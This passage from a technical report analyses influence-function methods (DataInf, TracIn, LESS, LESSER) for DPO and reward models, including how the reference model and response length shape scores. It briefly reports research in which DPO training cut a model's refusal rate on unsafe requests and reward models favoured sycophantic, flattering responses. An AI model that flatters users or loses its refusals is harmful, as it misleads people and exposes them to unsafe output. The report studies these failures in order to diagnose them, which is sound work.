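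Bergson users could avoid it by doing the subtraction themselves. The library's default loss is cross-entropy summed over tokens, so its gradient for a response is minus the gradient of the response's log-probability. If prompt tokens don't count toward the loss, users can get the DPO gradient difference by subtracting the chosen response's loss gradient from the rejected response's and multiplying the result by $\beta$. The subtraction also works after random projection, because projection is linear, but it fails if the software has already rescaled each response's gradient to length 1.

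### DataInf

Published influence scores for reward models and DPO, including those of Min and colleagues and Li and colleagues, mostly rely on DataInf, a 2024 method.

DataInf replaces the Hessian with the average outer product of the training gradients plus damping. Write $v_i$ for the gradient of the loss on comparison $i$. The matrix to invert is the average of $v_i v_i^\top + \lambda I$ over the dataset, where $I$ is the identity matrix. DataInf swaps the order of the two operations, inverting the matrix for each comparison and then averaging the inverses. Each inverse is now easy, because the Sherman-Morrison identity gives the inverse of a multiple of the identity plus a single outer product:

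$$(\lambda I + v_i v_i^\top)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{v_i v_i^\top}{\lambda + v_i^\top v_i}\right)$$

With $q$ for the query gradient and $v_z$ for the gradient of the comparison being scored, the result is

$$\mathcal{I}(z) \approx -\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\,q^\top v_z \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(q^\top v_i)(v_i^\top v_z)}{\lambda + v_i^\top v_i}\right]$$

The calculation then needs only dot products between gradients. In practice it runs layer by layer, and Min and colleagues bound the total error by $\sum_l O(d_l^2)$, where $d_l$ is the number of parameters in layer $l$. Doubling the number of parameters in every layer would quadruple the bound. LoRA lowers it by keeping the trainable layers small. The bound describes the worst case, and Min and colleagues point out that finding the actual error would require the exact calculation, which is computationally infeasible.

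DataInf averages the inverses of the per-example curvatures instead of inverting their average, which can cause a large error. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter and two examples whose squared gradients are 0 and 1, with damping of 0.01. The average curvature, including damping, is 0.51, and its inverse is 1.96. The separate inverses are 100 and 0.99, which average 50.5. The error is always in this direction, so DataInf overestimates how far the parameters can move.

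The formula also limits how much curvature DataInf can correct for. Without the sum, the score is the plain dot product divided by $\lambda$. The sum reduces the weight of some directions, but the fractional reductions over all perpendicular axes in a layer add up to less than 1. If one axis loses 60% of its weight, the percentage losses on all the others add up to less than 40%. An exact inverse could shrink the weights of thousands of axes by a factor of 100 each. In a layer with many parameters, DataInf should therefore behave much like a gradient dot product unless the query and the comparison both lie mainly along a few directions that most training gradients share.

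The two-parameter reward model from the previous section, with its eight labels on pairs A and B, shows both effects. With damping of 0.01, the exact formula gives a score of +0.69 to each majority label on pair B and −0.58 to each majority label on pair A. DataInf gives +8.95 and −2.55. It gets the signs right but makes a majority label on pair B look 3.5 times as influential as one on pair A, when the exact ratio is 1.2. The plain dot product gives a closer ratio of 2.3. Two parameters make this a harsh test, and the distortion in a real model could be larger or smaller. EK-FAC would recover this Hessian exactly if it received the feature differences as inputs, since the model is one linear layer with a single output.

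### DataInf's weight for confident comparisons

For comparisons, $v_i = -(1-p)\,g$, so the outer product in DataInf is $(1-p)^2\,gg^\top$. The Gauss-Newton term has $p(1-p)$ in place of $(1-p)^2$ because it averages over both possible labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, while DataInf uses the labels people gave.

| Probability the model gives to the label, $p$ | DataInf's weight, $(1-p)^2$ | Gauss-Newton weight, $p(1-p)$ |
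|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |

DataInf's weights and the Gauss-Newton weights agree on average if the model is calibrated, meaning that labels it gives a probability of 99% are correct 99% of the time. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair and 99 of them choose the response that the model favors at 0.99. DataInf's weights add up to $99 \times 0.0001 + 0.9801 = 0.99$, and the Gauss-Newton weights add up to $100 \times 0.0099 = 0.99$. But 99% of the curvature in DataInf comes from the one person who chose the other response.

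A reward model that has memorized its training labels is not calibrated on them. It may give nearly every label, including the mistaken ones, a probability of 0.99, which would make nearly all of DataInf's weights about 99 times too small. Min and colleagues trained for four passes through the data, so some memorization is likely.

How much this changes the scores depends on damping, because the denominator in DataInf's sum partly cancels the weight. Take a comparison whose gradient difference has a squared length of 100, with $\lambda = 1$. At $p = 0.5$, DataInf removes 96% of the contribution along $g$ in that comparison's term. At $p = 0.99$, it removes only 1%, whereas the Gauss-Newton weight would remove 50%. Comparisons that the model fits confidently therefore contribute almost nothing to DataInf's curvature estimate, even though they may be most of the dataset and would resist a change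 to the model.

### Compressing the gradients

DataInf needs dot products between many pairs of large gradients. Min and colleagues calculate that storing 100,000 of these gradients would take 15.6 terabytes. Without that much storage, DataInf has to compute each gradient at least twice.

Min and colleagues compress the gradients with OPORP (one permutation, one random projection). This method shuffles the 42 million entries of a gradient, multiplies each by +1 or −1 at random, divides them into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries, and sums each bin. All gradients get the same shuffle and the same signs. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, products of matching entries keep their value because both entries were multiplied by the same sign. Products of different entries in the same bin have random signs and average out to zero.

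Compression reduces each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, and the gradients for the whole dataset from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. For 100,000 comparisons and a validation set of 1,000, uncompressed DataInf took 28.8 hours, about 2.5 times as long as the compressed version. With compression, each further query needs only the gradients of its own validation set and another short calculation, so the time saved grows with the number of queries.

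Compression typically adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or 0.004, to the dot product of two gradients of length 1. This error matters more when the gradients are nearly perpendicular, because their dot product is close to 0. In the sycophancy experiment, the compressed and uncompressed scores had a correlation of 0.93.

Storing the compressed gradients might make DataInf's swap unnecessary. The Woodbury identity, which extends Sherman-Morrison to many outer products at once, reduces inverting the damped Gauss-Newton matrix to inverting an $n \times n$ matrix made from the dot products between gradient differences. This works because each comparison contributes only one direction of curvature. For 15,000 comparisons, the number in each of Min and colleagues' bias experiments, the smaller matrix has 225 million entries and takes up less than a gigabyte. Only an experiment could show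 whether compression noise would spoil the inverse.

### Gradient similarity

The approximation that takes the least compute leaves out the Hessian and uses the dot product $q^\top v_z$. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) justifies this dot product separately, by deriving it from a single training step. If a model takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, the query loss changes by approximately $-\eta\,q^\top v_z$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues simplify the influence function to this dot product before applying it to DPO. *ProDS* (2025) uses a related method for instruction tuning, with the gradients of DPO pairs as the query and single responses as the training examples.

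TracIn repeats the calculation at several points in training. Captum, a library that includes it, describes the score as a sum of gradient dot products over saved checkpoints. With this report's sign convention,

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{TracIn}}(z) = -\sum_c \eta_c\; q_c^\top v_{z,c}$$

where $c$ runs over the checkpoints and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate at each. For comparisons, the extra checkpoints matter because $1-p$ changes during training. A comparison that the final model fits confidently has a tiny gradient at the end, yet it may have done a lot to shape the model early on.

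TracIn's formula describes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) writes the rescaling as division by $\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon$, where $\hat v$ is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. LESS, a data selection method from 2024, includes this rescaling in its similarity score. Zhang, Wong and colleagues tested it with LoRA gradients from four checkpoints of a short warm-up run.

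The score depends on whether one gradient is rescaled or both. Fan and colleagues rescale only the training gradient, which predicts the effect of one Adam step. Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing* guide rescales both the training and query gradients, treating each rescaling as a rough version of $H^{-1/2}$, so together they approximate the inverse Hessian. If one parameter has a hundredth of another's curvature and a hundredth of its average squared gradient, rescaling once makes it count ten times as much, and rescaling twice makes it count a hundred times as much. Only rescaling twice matches the influence function, and it still treats each parameter separately, ignoring the curvature between them. The best rescaling for selecting data may also differ from the one used by the optimizer that trains the model. In Fan and colleagues' pretraining experiments, Adam's rescaling gave the best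 selection even when a different optimizer, Muon, trained the model.

### Cosine or dot product

LESS also uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. The gradient for a comparison is $-(1-p)\,g$, and dividing by its length removes the factor $1-p$. Cosine similarity therefore gives a label the same weight whether the model assigned it a high or low probability.

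In the two-parameter example, the dissenting label on pair A has an exact influence of +2.0 and each majority label on pair B has +0.67. Their cosine scores, with the sign reversed to match, are +0.95 and +0.99. The dissenting label is the most harmful by the exact score but comes second by cosine. Mislabeled comparisons stand out because their $1-p$ is large, so someone looking for them should probably prefer the dot product, or multiply the cosine by $1-p$. Cosine has the advantage of removing differences in gradient size that are unrelated to the label, such as the large gradients that Xie and colleagues found for responses with very different representations.

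Cosine similarity can also be high between randomly chosen batches. Zhang, Wong and colleagues compared the gradients of random batches of 128 supervised fine-tuning examples and found a median cosine similarity of 0.81 across 20 combinations of model and task. The gradients were similar because every batch shares the average gradient of the whole pool, which is large at the start of fine-tuning. When the researchers subtracted this average, two batches that LESS had chosen for the same task had a median similarity of 0.53, and a LESS batch and a random batch had a similarity of about zero.

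The problem is smaller for individual examples. If the gradients of two random batches of 128 examples have a cosine of 0.81, the part of each example's gradient that is specific to it must have roughly 30 times the squared length of the part it shares with other examples. The gradients of two random examples would then have a cosine of only about 0.03. The shared part still matters when the query is an average over many validation examples, because averaging shrinks the example-specific parts.

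For comparisons, the shared part of the gradients should also shrink during training. At a minimum of the average loss, the training gradients sum to zero, so subtracting their average changes nothing. Centering therefore matters less for a reward model near its minimum than for a model at an early checkpoint, where LESS computes its scores.

### Using only the output layer

Zhang, Wong and colleagues' main proposal, LESSER, is to compute gradients for the output layer only. These follow from a forward pass, without the expensive backward pass through the rest of the model. For a loss of the form $-\sum_t \alpha_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$, where $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability of token $y_t$ given the text before it and $\alpha_t$ is a fixed weight, the output-layer gradient is

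$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\pi_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the vector of predicted token probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for the actual token and 0s elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the final hidden state. Zhang, Wong and colleagues estimate that a pool of 197,196 examples would take 3.2 hours on one A100 processor, compared with 56.2 hours for LESS.

They didn't test comparisons, but the DPO gradient has this form, with a weight of $+\beta(1-p)$ on every token in the chosen response and $-\beta(1-p)$ on every token in the rejected one. The reward model case is even simpler because the scoring layer's gradient depends only on the margin and the two responses' final representations.

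Gradients that take less compute rank individual examples differently from full gradients. The median rank correlation between output-layer and full-gradient scores was 0.52, and with 5,000 examples selected for Llama-2-7B, LESSER and LESS shared on average under 4% of their combined selections. The models trained on those selections performed about equally well, probably because many different examples change a model in similar ways. These gradients are therefore fine for choosing training data, but less suited to finding the particular comparisons behind a trait, where people look at the ranking of individual examples.

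### How response length changes the gradient

In DPO, a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses contribute more terms to the gradient difference. *GAW-PO* (2026) notes that the standard loss weights every rejected token equally, whether or not the token contributed to the rejection.

The gradient's norm grows faster with response length when the tokens' gradients point in similar directions. If their directions are unrelated, the norm for a response with $T$ tokens is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so a 400-token response has twice the gradient norm of a 100-token one. If they all point the same way, the norm is proportional to $T$, and the 400-token response has four times the norm.

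Real token gradients probably have a bit of both. Suppose each is a shared vector $\mu$ plus an individual part of length $c$ in an unrelated direction. For responses with $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens, the gradient difference is

$$g = \beta\big[(T_w - T_l)\,\mu + \text{a remainder of length about } c\sqrt{T_w + T_l}\,\big]$$

If each response has 250 tokens, $\mu$ cancels and the remainder is about $22c$. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the remainder is still about $22c$, but the shared part is $300\mu$. Even if $\mu$ is only a tenth as long as $c$, the shared part is $30c$, which is larger than the remainder specific to the two responses.

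This matters for length-bias queries, in which the chosen response is always the shorter one. $\mu$ will appear with a positive sign in every training comparison whose chosen response is longer and with a negative sign in every query comparison, so their dot product will mark the training comparison as harmful whatever the responses contain. The effect is partly real, because a step along $\mu$ makes all tokens more probable, which raises the margin wherever the chosen response is longer. But a high score then gives very little information about why the labeler chose that response.

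If the model being trained generated the responses, the expected gradient of each token's log-probability is zero, so $\mu$ is zero on average. But it can be substantial when another model or a person wrote them. A reward model usually computes its score from the last token rather than summing over tokens, so response length can affect the gradient only through the representations.

Zhang, Wong and colleagues mention sequence length as a reason why methods such as LESS normalize gradients. Normalizing the whole gradient difference sets its norm to 1 but doesn't change its direction, so if $\mu$ dominated the difference before, it still does. Dividing each response's log-probability by its token count would cancel $\mu$. But it would also reverse the length effect, since the norm of the average of $T$ unrelated gradients is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and short responses would get the larger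 gradients. If the developer trained with the usual DPO loss, the scores would also be based on a different loss from the one used in training.

The same issue affects a method that uses gradient alignment to choose comparisons for DPO. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, want pairs whose DPO update improves a response quality score $s$ for a particular user. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Near the start of training, their exact expression for the improvement is proportional to

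$$s_w\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w^\top g_l\big) + s_l\big(g_w^\top g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

Evaluating this expression for every candidate pair takes a lot of compute, so the GAP-DPO method assumes that the two gradients are perpendicular and equally long. The expression then reduces to a constant times $s_w - s_l$, which requires no gradients.

Assuming perpendicular gradients is fairly harmless. If the gradients have the same length and a cosine of 0.9, the improvement is a tenth as large but has the same sign. Unequal gradient lengths can reverse the sign. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and a quality of 0.5, the rejected one has 100 tokens and a quality of 0.9, and the token gradients are unrelated. The simplified rule gives $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$ and rejects the pair. The exact expression is proportional to $4 \times 0.5 - 0.9 = 1.1$ and accepts it. Jin and colleagues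 report that responses to the same prompt have similar gradient lengths, which is more plausible when the responses have similar numbers of tokens.

### Costs and assumptions

The timings in this table come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of relative cost.

| Method | Main computation | Storage | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | About one training run | About 50 million numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, plus query gradients | Layers don't interact; a layer's inputs and output gradients are independent; the two responses enter as one example |
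| DataInf | At least two gradient passes; 28.8 hours for 100,000 comparisons | 15.6 TB to keep all gradients, or little if each pass recomputes them | The average of the inverses is close to the inverse of the average; the model is calibrated on its training labels |
| DataInf with OPORP | One gradient pass; 11.1 hours plus 92 seconds for 100,000 comparisons | 24.4 GB | As for DataInf, and dot products survive compression |
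| TracIn | One gradient pass per checkpoint | Saved checkpoints | Training is a series of small, plain gradient steps |
| LESS | One gradient pass at each of four checkpoints; 56.2 hours for 197,196 single responses | Checkpoints, Adam's running averages and projected gradients | Each parameter's curvature acts alone; gradient length carries no useful information |
| LESSER | One forward pass; 3.2 hours for 197,196 single responses | About 33 KB per example | The output layer's gradient stands in for the whole model's |

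## What does DPO's reference model do to the scores?

In DPO, the margin measures how far the model being trained has moved from a frozen reference model. A comparison's influence score therefore depends on the reference model as well as the two responses.

### The DPO influence formula

Write $\Lambda_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ for the current model's log-ratio, and $\Lambda_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity under the reference. The margin is then $m = \beta(\Lambda_\theta - \Lambda_{\text{ref}})$. As *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out, the reference's part is a constant offset for each example. A constant has no gradient, so the loss gradient keeps its earlier form, with the gradient difference $g$ equal to $\beta d$:

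$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,d, \qquad d = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

If the query is the DPO loss on a set $V$ of validation comparisons, the score of a training comparison $z$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\beta^2\,\big(1-\sigma(m_z)\big)\;\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\big(1-\sigma(m_v)\big)\; d_v^\top H^{-1} d_z$$

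If the reference changes but the current model does not, the vectors $d_z$ and $d_v$ stay the same, so every comparison still pushes the model in the same direction. The reference can change only the weights $1-\sigma(m)$ and the Hessian, whose Gauss-Newton term is the average of $\beta^2\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))\,dd^\top$. The version that Zhang and colleagues use has no Hessian, so the reference can change only the weights.

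### What the weights measure

DPO normally starts with the model equal to the reference. Every margin is then zero, and every comparison's gradient has the same weight, $\beta/2$. A mislabeled comparison gets the same weight as a correct one, even if the model assigns the chosen response a very low probability. Scores computed at the very start of training can therefore be used to find bad labels only through the directions of the gradients, whereas scores from a trained reward model also reflect its prediction error.

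Differences appear as the model moves away from the reference. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and two comparisons have the same $d$ and the same current log-ratio of 10, but the reference's log-ratio is 10 for the first and −20 for the second. The margins are then 0 and 3, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.047, so the first comparison's score is more than ten times the second's for any query.

The comparison on which the model hasn't changed gets the larger score. On the other comparison, the model has gone from strongly favoring the rejected response to favoring the chosen one. TracIn would recover some of that comparison's earlier effect, because both comparisons had a weight of 0.5 at the start.

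The offset can matter even more with other losses. Zhang and colleagues also derive scores for SLiC, a method whose loss is zero once the margin exceeds 1. With SLiC, the first comparison would have full weight and the second would score exactly zero.

A pair can also have a small weight even when the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, looked at training pairs for which a DPO model's implicit reward correctly favored the chosen response. In almost half of them, the model gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

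The offset usefully removes most of the difference that comes from length alone. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a 400-token response has a total of −400 and a 100-token response has −100. With no reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin would be −30 when the longer response is chosen and +30 when the shorter one is, giving weights of almost exactly 1 and 0 respectively. Subtracting the reference's log-ratio cancels this difference at the start of training.

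### The role of β

The factor $\beta^2$ in front of the formula is the same for every comparison, so it doesn't change their order. It cancels against the $\beta^2$ in the Gauss-Newton matrix if there is no damping. Without a Hessian, nothing cancels it, so raw scores from runs with different $\beta$ aren't comparable. For the same gradients and weights, scores from a run with $\beta = 0.01$ would be 100 times smaller than scores from a run with $\beta = 0.1$.

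The damping constant also needs care when $\beta$ changes. Going from $\beta = 0.1$ to $\beta = 0.01$ makes the Gauss-Newton curvature 100 times smaller, so an unchanged damping constant becomes 100 times larger relative to it. Most approximations drop the reward-curvature term. This is riskier when $\beta$ is small, because that term is proportional to $\beta$ while the Gauss-Newton term is proportional to $\beta^2$.

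$\beta$ controls how quickly the weights separate. Meng and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. If the log-ratio has risen by 30 since the start of training, these values give weights of 0.43, 0.18 and 0.047. With the smallest value, the weights stay close to uniform unless the log-ratios change much more.

A model trained to convergence would move further. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws:

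$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the data. A smaller $\beta$ gives a larger exponent, so the log-ratios change more and the final margins stay the same. Short training runs may stop well before reaching those margins.

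### When the reference was trained on the same responses

The reference model often depends on the comparison being scored, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is fixed and independent. The reference usually comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, which may come from the same comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting the reference to the chosen responses in the preference data if no suitable SFT model is available. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned on the chosen responses and then ran DPO on the same dataset. In such a pipeline, removing a comparison would change the reference and therefore the result of DPO.

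*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) derives how an example's influence passes from one training stage to the next. Its theorem covers parameters learned in the first stage and held fixed in the second, as a DPO reference model's are. The paper doesn't study DPO. The derivation below applies the theorem to the DPO loss, and no experiment appears to have tested it.

Let $\phi$ be the reference's parameters and $s(z,\phi) = -\log \pi_\phi(y_w \mid x)$ the SFT loss on the chosen response. Give comparison $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in both stages. The reference moves as in any influence function, where $H_{\text{SFT}}$ is the Hessian of the average SFT loss:

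$$\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = -H_{\text{SFT}}^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi s(z,\phi)$$

At the end of DPO, the gradient of the average DPO loss, plus $\epsilon$ times the gradient for $z$, must still be zero. Differentiating this condition now gives an extra term, because the average loss depends on $\phi$ as well as $\theta$:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z) \;-\; H^{-1} C\,\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon}$$

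The first term is the direct path, which the usual formula measures. The second is the indirect path through the reference. The matrix $C$ is the cross-derivative of the average DPO loss, meaning the rate at which its gradient in $\theta$ changes as $\phi$ changes. Since $\phi$ enters only through the offset in the margin,

$$C = -\,\text{average of }\; \beta^2\,\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\; d_\theta\, d_\phi^\top$$

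where $d_\theta$ is the current model's log-probability gradient difference and $d_\phi$ is the reference's. If DPO hasn't moved the model far, the two are nearly equal, and $C$ is approximately minus the Gauss-Newton matrix. Using that matrix for $H$ as well makes $-H^{-1}C$ approximately the identity. A shift in the reference then passes to the trained model about one for one.

This argument works only in directions where the comparisons supply curvature. In other directions, the comparisons don't move the model from its starting point, which is also the reference. Chen and colleagues model the effect of a starting point by adding a small penalty, $\alpha\lVert\theta-\phi\rVert^2$, to the later stage's loss. For DPO, this would add $2\alpha I$ to the Hessian and $-2\alpha I$ to $C$, so the trained parameters would shift one for one with the reference in every direction.

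If log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, the margin depends only on $\theta - \phi$. Moving the reference and the starting point by the same amount leaves the training problem unchanged, so the trained model moves by that amount too, even if training stops early. Pan and colleagues' formula gives the same answer for a fully trained model that can represent any distribution, because it contains $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a coefficient of 1.

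A toy example shows how large the indirect path's effect might be. Suppose a model can give only two responses, A and B, and three of four labelers choose A. SFT on the chosen responses sets the reference's log-ratio of A to B at $\ln 3$. DPO then fits a margin of $\ln 3$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the final log-ratio is $\ln 3 + 10\ln 3$, or 12.08. Removing one vote for A and repeating both stages gives $\ln 2 + 10\ln 2$, or 7.62. The total change is −4.46, of which −4.05 comes from the direct path and −0.41 from the indirect path through the reference.

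The indirect path contributes a tenth as much as the direct path because $\beta$ is 0.1. The indirect path's share could be much larger in practice, since a short DPO run goes only part of the way to its minimum, while a shift in the reference passes through in full. SFT also teaches the model what the two responses share, which DPO largely ignores.

### Which scores leave this out

Li and colleagues scored SFT and DPO separately and kept the reference fixed in the DPO scores, so those scores omit the indirect path. Zhang and colleagues also kept it fixed, but they fine-tuned their reference on a separate dataset, UltraChat, before running DPO on UltraFeedback. Removing an UltraFeedback comparison wouldn't have changed the reference, so they had no indirect path to include.

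The effect of the omission on Li and colleagues' scores depends on their DPO query, which is the DPO loss on pairs of the model's own outputs from before and after DPO. If a shift in the reference moves the trained model equally, the shift cancels out of the margin and the loss stays about the same. In the two-response example, the margin falls from $\ln 3$ to $\ln 2$ entirely through the direct path. The omission may therefore have changed their numerical scores very little.

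But the resulting scores don't cover behavior the model learned in SFT and kept. This behavior can be important, and Li and colleagues found that SFT accounted for most of the increase in stereotypical bias. Their SFT scores do cover it, but they can't be added to the DPO scores because each stage has its own query pairs and rescaling.

To estimate the total effect on an output, one could use the same query for both stages, such as the log-probability of a biased answer. By the derivation above, the total is roughly the DPO score plus the ordinary SFT score, without rescaling. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) uses EK-FAC and a penalty like Chen and colleagues' to trace a fine-tuned model's behavior to its pretraining data. Adapting this method to DPO would require adding $C$.

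### Choosing a query

The DPO loss isn't the only possible query. The table compares it with two others.

| Query | Query gradient | Where a fixed reference enters the score | Effect of a shift in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on a validation comparison | $-\beta(1-\sigma(m_v))\,d_v$ | Training weight, validation weight and Hessian | Nearly cancels |
| Implicit reward margin | $\beta\,d_v$ | Training weight and Hessian | Nearly cancels |
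| Log-probability of one response | $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | Training weight and Hessian | Passes through about one for one |

For the margin, a positive score means that the margin rises, so using minus the margin as the query keeps positive scores harmful.

At the start of DPO, the loss and the margin give the same ranking of training comparisons, because all validation weights are 0.5. Later the rankings can differ. Suppose two validation comparisons start with margins of 0 and end with margins of 4 and −2. The average margin rises from 0 to 1, but the average loss also rises, from 0.69 to 1.07. Zhang and colleagues saw both rise when they trained on the comparisons with the most favorable scores. The loss is the better query if the developer cares about how many comparisons the model gets wrong, since a few very large margins can't offset the failures.

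To tell whether the model has become more likely to produce the chosen response, the developer needs that response's log-probability, because neither query shows this. But the comparisons don't fix the log-probability's overall level, just as they don't fix that of a single response's reward in a reward model, so the answer probably depends more on the damping method than it does for a margin.

### A wider margin with a less likely chosen response

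The distinction matters because DPO often lowers the probability of both responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the chosen response's probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports this drop on test data as well as training data.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out what one gradient step does. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again standing for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step on a comparison changes those log-probabilities in proportion to

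$$\text{chosen: } \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w^\top g_l, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_w^\top g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

The chosen response's change in log-probability minus the rejected one's is proportional to $\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the step can't shrink the comparison's own margin. But the chosen response becomes less likely if $g_w^\top g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and their cosine is 0.8. The changes are then proportional to −0.6 for the chosen response and −2.4 for the rejected one. Lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's, but the margin still grows.

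This can happen in a single step only if the rejected response has the larger gradient. Longer responses tend to have larger gradients in DPO, so the risk is probably higher when the chosen response is short and the rejected one is similar but long.

Razin and colleagues found that the preferred answer's probability can drop sharply even after training on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was mostly harmless, because other spellings of "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the words that became more likely. In a more realistic experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4%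 to 33.4%.

An influence score based on the margin could make the comparisons that caused such a failure look helpful. A developer investigating the lost refusals should instead measure influence on the log-probability of a refusal, or of the harmful answer that replaced it.

Razin and colleagues found the responsible comparisons with a simpler measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they sum the model's final-layer hidden states over each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. The result is the negative of Jian and colleagues' expression for the chosen response, with hidden states in place of gradients. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, filtering out comparisons with high CHES scores prevented the loss of refusals. CHES measures only a comparison's effect on its own chosen response,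 whereas an influence score can measure its effect on any response.

### Losses without a reference

Some methods drop the reference. The best-known is probably SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced. Its margin uses average log-probabilities per token and subtracts a target $\gamma$:

$$m_{\text{SimPO}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma$$

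SimPO keeps the form of the influence formula but divides each response's gradient by its number of tokens, which changes the direction of the gradient difference. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the rejected response's gradient counts four times as much, relative to the chosen one's, as it does in DPO. Scores for a SimPO model therefore need the SimPO gradient, and replacing only the DPO weights isn't enough.

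SimPO's weights also differ between comparisons from the start. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) notes that SimPO's initial probability ratio is close to $e^\gamma$, while DPO's is 1. For one of their models, Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, which gives a starting weight of about 0.83 if the two responses have equal average log-probabilities. If the averages are −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.1 for the rejected one, the weight is 0.73. With the averages reversed, it is 0.90. A comparison whose chosen response has the lower average log-probability can therefore stand out before any preference training.

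The indirect path mostly disappears too, because the SFT model no longer enters the loss and can affect the result only as a starting point. With Chen and colleagues' penalty, a shift in the SFT model along an axis with curvature $h$ is multiplied by $2\alpha/(h+2\alpha)$ in the final model. This factor is close to zero where the comparisons constrain the model strongly and close to one where they constrain it weakly. For DPO, the factor is about one everywhere. In the two-response example, if A and B have the same length, SimPO reaches a log-ratio proportional to $(\ln 3 + \gamma)/\beta$ regardless of the SFT model.

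*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes other methods that keep a reference but update it during training. If the developer replaces the reference with a copy of the current model, all margins return to zero and all weights to 0.5. To score such a model, the developer has to save the reference used at each checkpoint.

Dropping the reference model doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, because SimPO's loss still depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. Meng and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ tended to lower the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The log-probability of a single response therefore remains a useful query for SimPO models.

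## Can the scores find the comparisons behind length bias and sycophancy?

Influence scores can trace a trait to particular comparisons only if the model learned the trait from some of them. Preference datasets clearly favor longer responses, but the evidence that they favor sycophantic ones is weaker.

### How skewed preference datasets are

*BA-DPO* (2026) measures the skew toward longer responses in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four people. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the judgments. The skew is milder in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of people's choices between two responses from an AI assistant. Labelers chose the longer response in 57% of the 6,121 held-out comparisons that Min and colleagues used from it.

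Longer responses are often better, so neither figure measures bias by itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from substance by having a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one trait while keeping the rest of the content the same. They did this for length, sycophancy, vagueness, jargon and list formatting, and compared people's choices with those of reward models trained on the public Skywork preference data. On average, the strengthened trait correlated +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so a reward model can rely on a cue that people don't favor.

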